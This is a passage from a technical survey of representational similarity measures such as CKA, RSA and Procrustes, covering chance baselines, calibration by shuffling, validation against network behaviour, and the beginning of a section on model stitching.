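With only four inputs, even a perfect similarity score is weak evidence that two networks agree. Networks A and B have a CKA of 1, the highest possible score. Shuffling the rows of B's activation matrix mismatches the pictures, so that A's response to a red square might be paired with B's response to a blue circle. Of the 24 possible row orders, 8 give a CKA of 1 and the other 16 give 0.5, so a random pairing gives a perfect score a third of the time and never less than 0.5.

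Raw similarity scores have no natural zero or unit. Unrelated networks rarely score 0, and their scores vary with the measure, the number of inputs and the width of the layers. The same change to a network can also shift its scores by different amounts. For example, D's loss of shape lowers its similarity to A by 0.29 but its similarity to C by only 0.01.

### Wide layers look alike by chance

Suppose that two layers, with $d$ and $d'$ units, respond to $n$ inputs with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance between any unit in one layer and any unit in the other is 0. The covariance in a finite sample misses 0 by a little, and Gröger and colleagues calculate that the squared miss averages $1/(n-1)$. CKA's numerator adds up squares, so the misses accumulate instead of cancelling out. If $\tilde{C}$ is the table of all $d \times d'$ sample covariances, then

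$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{C}\|_F^2 = \frac{d\,d'}{n-1}.$$

The denominator multiplies the sizes of the two layers' own covariance tables. These are about $\sqrt{d}$ and $\sqrt{d'}$ when inputs greatly outnumber units, so unrelated layers of equal width score about $d/(n-1)$. In wider layers, chance inflates the denominator too. An approximation in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* covers both cases, and for equal widths it reduces to

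$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d}{d + n + 1}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers of 128 units score about 0.11, layers of 1,024 units about 0.50, and layers of 4,096 units about 0.80. Raising the number of inputs to 10,000 lowers the score for the 1,024-unit layers to 0.09. A researcher who compares small, medium and large models on the same 1,024 inputs could therefore see scores rise with model size even when the layers are unrelated.

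The formula assumes that units are independent, but in real layers they are not. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, find that the chance level grows with a layer's effective dimension (roughly, the number of directions along which its activity varies substantially) as well as its width. Width also inflates the scores of networks that do agree. Gröger and colleagues prove that if layers share a signal and the number of inputs is fixed, their CKA tends to 1 as the layers widen, whatever it would be with unlimited inputs.

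Neighbour overlap has a much lower floor, the $k/(n-1)$ given earlier, which is just under 0.01 with $k = 10$ and 1,024 inputs. This is the probability that any one of an input's $k$ neighbours in one representation is also a neighbour in an unrelated one. It does not depend on width, which is fixed for each model, and researchers can keep $k$ the same across models. Scores from input sets of different sizes still aren't comparable. Shi and colleagues point out that adding inputs at a fixed $k$ brings each input's nearest neighbours closer, so the measure tests agreement at a finer scale and the overlap tends to fall.

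In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA's floor stayed near zero at every width, while Procrustes scores rose with width, much as CKA scores did. Mean CCA was most inflated when the number of units roughly equalled the number of inputs, and PWCCA approached its maximum from that point on.

### The best of many layers

Many researchers compare every pair of layers and report the highest score, because they rarely know in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs that could score high by chance, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

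Suppose that the chance scores have mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, with an upper tail no heavier than a normal distribution's. The probability that a given pair exceeds $\mu$ by $t$ is then at most $\exp(-t^2/2\sigma^2)$, and the probability that any of $M$ pairs does so is at most $M$ times that. This limit drops below 1 only when $t$ passes $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln M}$, which is 3.2σ for 144 pairs and 3.9σ for 2,304. From this, Gröger and colleagues derive

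$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max S\big] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $S$ stands for the $M$ scores and $C$ is a constant. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so a real network offers fewer independent opportunities than its number of layers suggests, and the inflation is smaller. It doesn't vanish, though, and it comes on top of the effect of width. Deep models are usually wide as well, so their highest score comes from a larger pool of scores that are already too high.

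### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct both inflations by comparing a score with scores from the same data when the inputs are paired at random. The procedure for two layers has five steps.

1. Compute the score on the correctly paired inputs, $s_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, leave the other alone, and compute the score again. Do this $K$ times.
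3. Sort all $K + 1$ scores from lowest to highest. The threshold $\tau$ is the score at position $(1-\alpha)(K+1)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated rate of false alarms, usually 0.05.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as $s_{\text{obs}}$, add 1, and divide by $K + 1$. This is the p-value.
5. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

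$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

For example, 19 shuffles plus the observed score give 20 scores, and the threshold is the 19th lowest. Suppose two wide layers have a CKA of 0.62 and their shuffled scores range from 0.48 to 0.52. The observed score is the highest of the 20, so the threshold is 0.52, the p-value is 1/20, and the calibrated score is 0.10/0.48, or 0.21. If two narrow layers have a CKA of only 0.40 but their highest shuffled score is 0.12, their calibrated score is 0.28/0.88, or 0.32, which is stronger evidence of agreement than the wide pair shows, despite the lower raw score.

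If 0.62 was the highest score among 144 layer pairs, it should be compared with the highest scores from shuffled data. Each shuffle applies the same reordering to every layer of one network, recomputes all 144 scores and keeps the highest. If the largest of the 19 maxima is 0.56, the calibrated score drops to 0.06/0.44, or 0.14. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best isn't enough, because this still favours pairs that scored high by chance. When Gröger and colleagues tried separate calibration on artificial models made of pure noise, the scores kept rising with depth.

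In practice they recommend at least 200 shuffles. This takes little compute for CKA, because each shuffle only reorders a table of inner products that the researcher already has. The guarantee on false alarms requires the inputs to be interchangeable. Frames from the same video are not, so researchers would have to keep the grouping intact by shuffling frames within videos or swapping whole videos.

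Scoring above chance is also easy. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models, and every pair scored above chance, most with the smallest p-value that the number of shuffles allowed. Two networks that responded only to a picture's brightness would do so too. The size of the calibrated score is more informative. After calibration, most of CKA's apparent growth with model size disappears, although Shi and colleagues dispute how the calibration procedure treats maxima.

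For CKA alone, a formula can replace the shuffling. Much of the inflation comes from the diagonals of the two tables of inner products, where each input meets itself. Those entries are never negative, and they grow with width whether or not the networks agree. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero, which gives tables $\mathring{K}$ and $\mathring{K}'$, and replaces the numerator with

$$H(K, K') = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathring{K}\mathring{K}') + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top \mathring{K}\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top \mathring{K}'\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2\,\mathbf{1}^\top \mathring{K}\mathring{K}'\mathbf{1}}{n-2}\right],$$

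where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and the last two terms take care of centring. The denominator becomes $\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(K',K')}$. Unrelated networks then score about 0, and slightly negative scores are possible. Gröger and colleagues found that debiased and calibrated CKA agree closely.

The correction matters most for brain recordings, which often have far more voxels than images. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* compares two image networks with fMRI scans and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer in both networks, even when the researchers shuffled the brain responses, and for MEG the shuffled and correctly paired scores were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly paired fMRI data, but it showed no alignment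 for MEG. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), debiasing corrects for having few inputs but leaves a bias in the denominator from recording only some of the neurons.

### Noise in the inputs and in the training data

Chance raises scores, whereas noisy inputs generally lower them. Studies of vision and language models often pair each image with a single caption, which mentions some parts of the scene, omits others and uses one of many possible wordings. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, splits a language model's representation of a caption into a part common to all captions of the scene and a part specific to that caption. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with one another and with any noise on the image side, then

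$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{obs}} = \mathrm{CKA}^{*} \cdot A_x \cdot A_y, \qquad A(r) = \frac{\|B\|_F}{\|B + W/r\|_F}.$$

CKA* is the alignment of the common parts, and $A_x$ and $A_y$ are reliability factors between 0 and 1 for the two sides. $B$ is the covariance of the common part, $W$ is the covariance of the specific part, and $r$ is the number of captions averaged.

Kutlu compared the vision model DINOv2 with 16 language models on 5,000 video clips that had 20 captions each. With single captions, MiniLM, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters, scored 0.268, while Pythia-6.9B, which is about 300 times larger, scored 0.171. But MiniLM's reliability factor was 0.577 and Pythia's was 0.350. Correcting for reliability reversed the order, with 0.516 for MiniLM and 0.546 for Pythia. MiniLM had scored higher because it was less sensitive to wording, not because its representations of the scenes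 were more similar to DINOv2's.

The correction passed a demanding check on these clips. Kutlu used two captions per clip to predict the scores for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions, with a mean error of at most 0.004. The equivalent test on 3,200 photographs missed the precision target Kutlu had set in advance, so the corrected scores for photographs are less certain. Corrected scores become meaningless when reliability is close to zero. In one layer of the smallest Pythia model, the correction raised a raw CKA of 0.004 to 0.919.

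Caption noise can also raise a score if both networks receive the same noise. The median raw CKA between two language models was 0.525 when they read the same caption of a clip and 0.070 when they read different ones. Kutlu concludes that two language models should read separate captions if their score will be compared with scores between vision and language. That is right for studying how models represent scenes, but there is no reason to remove the effect of shared wording when studying how they represent sentences, since the wording is part of the input.

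Noise in the training data changes the networks themselves. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate samples from the same noisy source. For a two-layer linear network they derived the correlation between the directions that the two networks learn:

$$\rho = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR} + 1/(a-1)} & a > 1 \\[2ex] \dfrac{a \cdot \mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR} + 1/(1-a)} & a < 1 \end{cases}$$

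SNR is the ratio of signal to noise, and $a$ is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. With an SNR of 5, the correlation is 0.36 at $a = 0.5$, 0 at $a = 1$, 0.33 at $a = 1.1$, and 0.83 at $a = 2$. More data can therefore make two networks less alike. The correlation is lowest at the interpolation threshold, where the network can only just fit every training example, including the noise. Umar and Laio also found a dip near this threshold in networks that classify photographs, and lower alignment when more of the training labels were wrong. Calibration should not remove this effect, because the networks do differ. But a low score may reflect noisy labels or an amount of data near the threshold, rather than a difference in design.

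### Vowels as an external standard

Calibration sets the zero point of a score, but it can't show whether a comparison between models is correct. Khaous and Wisniewski could check this in their vowel study because their reference came from acoustics, not a model. Each vowel has two main resonances, or formants, which track the height of the tongue and how far back it sits. Plotting one formant against the other gives each vowel a position, and the distances between these positions form a reference table.

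The recordings were of read speech, and the 15 languages had between 5 and 28 vowel categories each. For each of the 27 representations, Khaous and Wisniewski averaged the activity for each vowel category, computed the distances between categories, and used RSA to correlate these distances with the reference. They then built a scale from controls, with an untrained network at 0% and a perfect match with the reference at 100%. The last column below gives each median score on this scale.

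| Representation | Median RSA score | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| The reference compared with itself | 0.99997 | 100% |
| Pre-trained speech and audio models (8) | 0.9003 | 80% |
| Spectral features, computed without learning (3) | 0.8535 | 71% |
| Neural audio compressors (4) | 0.8421 | 68% |
| Raw formant measurements (1) | 0.7571 | 51% |
| Untrained networks (9) | 0.5024 | 0% |
| An image model given pictures of the sound (2 versions) | 0.3298 | −35% |

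An untrained network already scores 0.50 here, a value that looks respectable for a correlation. Which score to treat as zero therefore depends on the question. Shuffling gives the right baseline for testing whether two systems are related at all, while an untrained network gives the right one for measuring what training has added. On this scale, pre-training adds about 9% over simple spectral features.

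That advantage is smaller than the variation caused by the choice of vowels. English has 28 categories in this dataset, so Khaous and Wisniewski could draw 500 random subsets at each of several sizes and recompute the gap between one pre-trained model and one set of spectral features. The gap was 0.0545, but two analysts who each picked five vowels would get gaps that differ by 0.146 on average, which is the shift mentioned earlier. Restricting the draws to sets as spread out as those of real languages removed only about a fifth of the variation.

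The average gap differed by only 0.005 between 5 and 28 categories, about one standard error. But the standard deviation between draws fell from 0.144 with five vowels to 0.023 with twenty, so with a larger set the result depends much less on which vowels the analyst includes.

Other routine decisions also affected the results, though these effects are less clearly established. Merging the 28 English vowels into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest by 0.03, which makes poor models look better than they are. In Polish, the only language where spectral features came out ahead, discarding vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds shrank their lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Reporting each model at its best layer, which gives it an advantage over a single-layer baseline, accounted for 46% of the typical margin. The advantage of pre-training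 stayed at 7% to 9% of each measure's own scale across RSA, CKA and Procrustes.

Rankings of models mostly stayed the same under these choices. Rankings of the 27 representations based on two random sets of 14 English vowels had a correlation of 0.93, and changing the distance measure or the minimum vowel length gave correlations just as high. Part of this stability comes from how easy it is to tell trained networks from untrained ones. Among only the 16 trained and spectral representations, the correlation was 0.84 between sets of 14 vowels and 0.31 between sets of five. The Spanish data have only five vowels, and the Mandarin data have seven.

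Changing the distance measure substantially reordered the languages when they were ranked by score. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.43, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. The ranking by size of the pre-training advantage was also unstable, with a correlation of about 0.5 under either change. A claim that a multilingual model represents Thai vowels better than Turkish ones could therefore depend on an unreported default in the analysis. The figures for vowel subsets come only from English and may not apply to images or text, but the underlying problem does, because researchers choose their inputs before they apply any similarity measure.

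### What a study has to report

To interpret a CKA of 0.7 between two networks, a reader needs to know what unrelated networks would have scored, which depends on the number of inputs, the layer widths and the version of CKA. For neighbour overlap, it also depends on $k$. The simplest way to supply this context is to report the threshold from shuffling beside the raw score, along with the number of shuffles and how related inputs were handled. Researchers who searched over layers should state how many pairs of layers they tried and calibrate the maximum score, or else compare the networks at the same relative depth.

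A report of a similarity score should describe the inputs in as much detail as the measure. Khaous and Wisniewski recommend listing each category, because four summary statistics of how the vowels were spread explained only a tenth of the variation in the gap. They also recommend repeating the analysis under several rules for selecting inputs, because the shortcut they tested did not predict a rule's effect. For inputs such as captions, Kutlu recommends at least two observations of each scene and a reliability figure for each side. Calling a score high, rather than just above chance, also requires reference points on the same inputs, such as an untrained network of the same design for the low end and the agreement between repeated measurements for the high end.

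## Do similarity scores track what a network does?

A similarity score well above chance shows that two networks arrange the same inputs in similar ways. Researchers often also infer that the networks do similar things, or that a model resembling a brain region does the same job as that region. That inference is only safe if scores fall when behaviour differs and stay high when it doesn't. Testing this requires networks whose differences in behaviour are already known.

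### Sensitivity and specificity

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) borrows two criteria from statistics. A similarity measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning that it does not respond to other changes.

One test of specificity compared BERT models trained from different random seeds, which set the starting weights. Such models make similar predictions, so their corresponding layers should be similar. But when measured with PWCCA, the seventh layer of one model was further from the seventh layer of another than from any other layer in its own model. CKA did better on this test.

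The sensitivity test gave the opposite result. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with those of lowest variance. At each stage they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a layer's activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For each similarity measure, they counted the deletions as detectable once these changed the representation more than a change of seed did. CKA reached that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance reached it with about 85% deleted and accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted and accuracy at 75%.

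Ding and colleagues ran a more systematic test. They collected many representations, took the one with the highest accuracy as a reference, and measured how dissimilar each of the others was to it and how much their accuracies differed. The table gives the rank correlation between dissimilarity and accuracy difference for language models. A value of 1 would mean that representations less similar to the reference always differed more from it in accuracy.

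| What varied | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe on question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences built to defeat a word-matching shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
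| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was at or near the top on each of the first three tests. The reason is clearest when two layers have the same principal directions but spread their activity along them differently. In this case, the squared Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences in spread, so moderate differences affect it noticeably. The same differences barely affect CKA and don't affect CCA at all.

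The antonym and number tests are more worrying because no measure did well on them. This may be because the models' accuracies varied less there than on the shortcut test, where they ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. That wide range also casts doubt on the original specificity test. Changing the seed can greatly alter behaviour on unusual inputs, so some of PWCCA's response to seeds reflected real differences in behaviour.

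### Changing CKA without changing the answers

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, looked for ways to change CKA without changing a network's answers. Their basic method is to shift the representations of a group of inputs by the same distance in the same direction. If moving in that direction doesn't affect the next layer, the output stays the same. But the shift changes the table of inner products, which increasingly depends on which group each input belongs to.

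As the distance grows without limit, the CKA between the original and the shifted version approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|x_i\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D_{\text{eff}}},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of inputs that stay put (at most half), $\bar{x}_S$ is their average representation, and $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the layer's effective dimension.

Network C is an example of such a shift. It is A with the two red pictures moved 4 units further along the colour axis and the result centred. The same rule still separates red from blue, but CKA drops from 1 to 0.78. Moving the red pictures even further would lower it to 1 × 1/2 × √2, or about 0.71.

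CKA drops much further when a single input moves away from thousands of others. With 10,000 images, an effective dimension of 100 and an outlier of typical length, CKA approaches 10/9,999, or about 0.001, as the outlier moves farther away, even though the other 9,999 representations are identical. The outlier has to move a long way for this to happen, but Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect on a trained image classifier. They also shifted the representations of a whole class of images without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell towards zero, while a single linear classifier remained more than 90% accurate on both the original and shifted representations.

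In one experiment, they manipulated CKA through training. They took a trained image classifier and computed its CKA map, the table of scores between every pair of its layers. They then continued training with two objectives, one that kept the outputs close to the original network's and one that pulled the map towards a target they chose. The procedure reduced the weight on the second objective whenever accuracy dropped too far and increased it otherwise.

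The original network was 85.9% accurate. Versions trained to make all their layers look alike, or as different as possible, were 85.5% and 85.4% accurate. Davari and colleagues also produced similarity maps that looked like a Christmas tree and a carrot, with accuracies of 85.5% and 85.7%. In the network trained to make its layers look alike, they found that part of one class had moved away from everything else. This is the same change used in the theory, although the training did not specify it.

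This is strong evidence that a CKA map alone does not show how well a network performs. It is weaker evidence about ordinary research, where nobody trains networks to distort the score, although outliers do occur naturally. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a few dominant images caused the large blocks of apparently similar layers in CKA maps of big networks. Networks with similar accuracy on one set of test images may also still differ on other inputs. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to discredit CKA, and advise using it alongside other measures.

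### Six tests for 24 measures

These early studies each examined a handful of measures. The *ReSi* benchmark (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) covers 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (linked items, such as papers that cite one another).

Two of its six tests use behaviour directly. They compare networks that differ only in random seed. One checks whether less similar representations go with larger gaps in accuracy, and the other whether they go with larger differences in the networks' predictions on individual inputs. The other four tests rely on differences that the experimenters built in. Three use groups of networks trained with different amounts of label scrambling, different exposure to an artificial clue that gives away the answer, or different amounts of distortion in the training data. A good measure should score networks from the same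 group as more similar than networks from different groups. The sixth test checks whether layers further apart in one network get lower similarity scores.

The table shows results for six of the measures. The first number in each cell is for BERT on film reviews and the second is for ResNet-18, an image classifier, on photographs of 100 kinds of object. The scores for scrambled labels, artificial clues and distorted data reach 1 when a measure separates the groups perfectly. The other scores are rank correlations, which are positive when the measure behaved as expected. Neighbour overlap is the Jaccard version.

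| Test | RSA | SVCCA | PWCCA | CKA | Procrustes | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | −0.23 / 0.06 | −0.08 / 0.29 | −0.33 / −0.02 | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Different predictions | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.47 / 0.21 | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Scrambled labels | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
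| Artificial clues | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Distorted data | 0.61 / 0.98 | 0.61 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Layer order | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.64 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

No measure was best overall. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Neighbour overlap did best for images, and measures based on neighbours also did well for graphs. Procrustes ranked in the top half for all three. PWCCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly but almost completely failed to order ResNet-18's.

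Seemingly minor choices also mattered, such as whether Procrustes first rescales both representations to the same overall size. Rescaling lowered its score for detecting scrambled labels on BERT from 0.86 to 0.49, but raised its correlation with differences in predictions on a graph network from −0.18 to 0.63.

The tests of accuracy and predictions are hard because networks that differ only in seed differ little. Ten networks also provide only 45 pairs, so small gaps between measures on these tests mean little. The tests with built-in differences assume that networks trained differently represent inputs differently, which the experimenters could not fully guarantee. The scores on artificial clues are still informative, because nearly every measure in the table identified which image classifiers relied on a planted clue, but none did so reliably for BERT.

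### Comparing mistakes as well as accuracy

Two networks can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) therefore compared the errors of 19 vision models as well as their accuracy in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations, mostly from its second-last layer, and compared the resulting decisions in several ways, such as which classes each model confused and which images it got wrong. The 20 datasets they used included silhouettes, faces, flowers and pictures in unusual styles.

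Procrustes and linear CKA agreed best with these comparisons of behaviour. Linear predictivity, a common measure in neuroscience of how well a regression can predict one system's activity from another's, agreed only moderately. On images whose shape and texture belong to different objects, Procrustes clearly separated trained models from untrained ones, while linear predictivity did not. A measure that matches individual units was better at separating convolutional networks from Transformers. The behavioural comparisons agreed with one another more than the similarity measures did.

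CKA did well in Bo and colleagues' study but only moderately well on ReSi's image tests. The most likely explanation is the choice of networks. Bo and colleagues compared different designs and included untrained networks, which differ much more than copies of one design trained from different seeds. Their definition of behaviour may also have favoured CKA. They used the decisions of linear classifiers, and Harvey and colleagues proved that CKA measures the average agreement between linear readouts.

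A classifier trained afterwards, called a probe, shows what information a layer contains, but the network may not use that information. For example, a probe could read the colour perfectly from E's second unit, even though that unit doesn't affect the network's output. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* avoids this problem by disabling groups of units and testing whether similarity measures track the resulting changes in the network's own performance.

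### Easy features take up most of the variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that networks often don't use more variance for features that matter more to their behaviour. This weakens the case for CKA's emphasis on high-variance directions.

They trained small networks on strings of 32 binary inputs to give two answers at once. The easy answer copied one of the inputs, and the hard one reported whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The networks gave both answers perfectly on new strings, and each answer had its own output, so the two features were equally important to the task. Yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the layer before the output. A plot of that layer's two strongest principal components showed two clusters, separated entirely by the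 easy feature.

The network still used the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues estimated the direction in which that feature changed the representation. When they pushed the activations along this direction, the network's answers about the hard feature reversed and its answers about the easy feature did not change.

The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in many ways, since the gap vanished when the researchers trained networks on that feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs. Features that were rare in the training data also took up less variance, as did those that came later in a Transformer's output. The bias isn't universal. In one experiment, image networks with connections that skip layers favoured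 shape over colour, although shape was harder to learn.

This makes both high and low scores harder to interpret. Suppose the example networks had to report both colour and shape. C could do this perfectly, with colour taking up 90% of its variance, and D could not do it at all, yet their CKA would still be 0.99. Conversely, two networks that learned the same features in a different order can behave alike but have different representations. *Representation biases* (2025) makes the same point about RSA and principal component analysis, which can lead researchers to focus on only some of the features a system uses.

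### Inputs as points and units as points

Researchers can turn an activation matrix into a cloud of points in two ways. Using the rows gives one point per input, and the layout shows which inputs a later layer could tell apart. Neuroscientists call this the decoding manifold. Using the columns gives one point per unit, and units with similar responses lie close together. This is the encoding manifold, although in practice researchers process the responses before plotting it.

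Similarity scores can disagree with what a network does. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026), Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues report that decoding manifolds in the mouse retina and visual cortex both group clearly by stimulus. But retinal neurons form separate clusters that match known cell types, while neurons in the visual cortex form a smooth continuum.

RSA, CKA and Procrustes all compare the layout of the inputs. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, the source of the earlier experiment on handwritten digits, adds a measure of how the units are laid out. It uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of points by matching their pairwise distances as closely as possible, without requiring a known correspondence between the points. Applied directly to the columns of the example matrices, it would distinguish D from E, whose CKA is 1, because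 D's two units are 2 apart and E's are in the same place. It would not distinguish A from B, because the distance between units is the same in both, even though only A has a unit for colour.

In the digit experiment, Bertram and colleagues gradually increased the pressure on units to specialise. At a moderate setting, CKA with the original network was 0.990, while the similarity of the unit layouts had fallen to 0.706. At the strongest setting, layout similarity was 0.284, while CKA had fallen only to 0.936. Accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 98.3%.

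At the setting the researchers studied most closely, units that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected in the specialised networks than in the normal ones, and different digits relied on less overlapping sets of units. Behaviour differed much less. Average accuracy on heavily blurred digits was 31.8% for the normal networks and 28.2% for the specialised ones, and the gap was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled several levels of blur. The experiment is good evidence that similar scores can hide different internal organisation, but it provides little evidence about whether they hide important differences in behaviour.

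Recordings from real neurons gave a similar result. Bertram and colleagues took two samples of about 100 neurons from a population of 1,139 retinal neurons, one spread across the encoding manifold and the other packed into ten tight clusters. Compared with the full population, the spread-out sample had a CKA of 0.97 and the clustered one 0.98, although the clustered sample covered far less of the range of neurons. The scores differed more in a network trained to predict activity in the mouse brain, where CKA was 0.94 for the spread-out sample and 0.85 for the clustered one.

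### Choosing a measure for the purpose

Defenders of similarity measures can accept most of these results. No single number could capture every way two networks differ, so a measure that does badly on one test may be right for another. Klabunde and colleagues draw this conclusion from ReSi, and Bertram and colleagues say that their findings limit what the standard measures can support but don't invalidate them. In their earlier survey, Klabunde and colleagues treat comparisons of representations and outputs as complementary, since either can show a difference that the other misses. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* found that networks often function alike despite low representational similarity, so a low score isn't necessarily a mistake.

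On this view, disagreement between measures is useful. It takes both the CCA of 1 and the CKA of 0.78 to show that emphasis changes between A and C without any loss of information. The same reasoning explains why PWCCA responded to BERT's weak components long before CKA did.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the measures contradict one another, but knowing the purpose isn't enough to choose a measure. For the same purpose, tracking differences in predictions, PWCCA's correlation was 0.38 on one of ReSi's graph networks and −0.32 on BERT. A researcher would also need to validate the measure on the same kind of network, and for brains there are rarely cases with known answers to validate it on.

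Agreement between measures can also be misleading. RSA, CKA and Procrustes led to the same conclusion about the digit networks because they all compare how each network arranges the inputs, so three high scores are closer to one piece of evidence than to three independent ones.

To tell whether two networks behave alike on a particular task, comparing their outputs is simpler and more reliable than using similarity scores. The scores are more useful when nobody knows which inputs will expose a difference. In Ding and colleagues' shortcut test, the measures used only activations on ordinary sentences, yet they correlated at about 0.5 with differences in accuracy on sentences designed to make the models fail. That correlation is strong enough to make the scores useful as a warning that two models may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, but too weak to guarantee that they will behave the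 same. On the antonym and number tests, it mostly disappeared.

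## Can one network use another network's representation?

Similarity scores predict behaviour only loosely, so some researchers include behaviour in the definition of agreement. This is called functional alignment, and it takes two forms. Two complete networks agree in their outputs if they give the same answers to the same inputs. Their internal representations are compatible if one network can finish a task starting from an intermediate layer of the other.

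### Agreement of outputs

Klabunde and colleagues point out that comparing networks' outputs usually requires no access to their internals, so it works even for a model whose weights are secret. The simplest measure is the share of inputs for which both networks give the same answer. Any two accurate networks score highly on this measure because they agree whenever both are right.

Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020, corrects for accuracy. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of inputs that both networks get right or both get wrong, and let $p$ and $p'$ be their accuracies. If their mistakes were independent, this share would be $c_{\text{exp}} = pp' + (1-p)(1-p')$. The score is

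$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two networks that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of inputs by chance. If they match on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same inputs.

Most classifiers also give a probability for each class. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, compare these probabilities using a measure adapted from Goel and colleagues:

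$$\text{agreement probability} = \frac{g(x)^\top h(x)}{\max\big(g(x)^\top g(x),\; h(x)^\top h(x)\big)}$$

Here $g(x)$ and $h(x)$ are the two networks' lists of class probabilities for input $x$. The numerator is the probability that an answer drawn at random from one list matches an answer drawn at random from the other. The denominator gives identical lists a score of 1 and stops confident predictions from dominating the average. If one network gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4, both predict "cat", but their agreement probability is 0.58/0.82, or 0.71.

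All five example networks name the colour without error, so every pair agrees perfectly by any measure of their answers. Researchers have to test the layer itself to find out that D has lost the shape.

### How stitching works

Stitching joins the first part of one network, the front network $f$, to the last part of another, the end network $g$. It has five steps.

1. Take two trained networks and freeze their weights.
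2. Cut the front network after layer $i$ and the end network after layer $j$. Keep the front network's early layers and the end network's later ones.
3. Connect them with a simple map $T$, which converts the front network's activations into a vector of the size that the end network expects.
4. Train the map, and nothing else, on the training data.
5. Run the stitched network on new data and compare its performance with that of the intact end network.

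The stitched network computes

$$h = g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i},$$

where $f_{\le i}$ is the part of the front network up to layer $i$ and $g_{>j}$ is the part of the end network after layer $j$.

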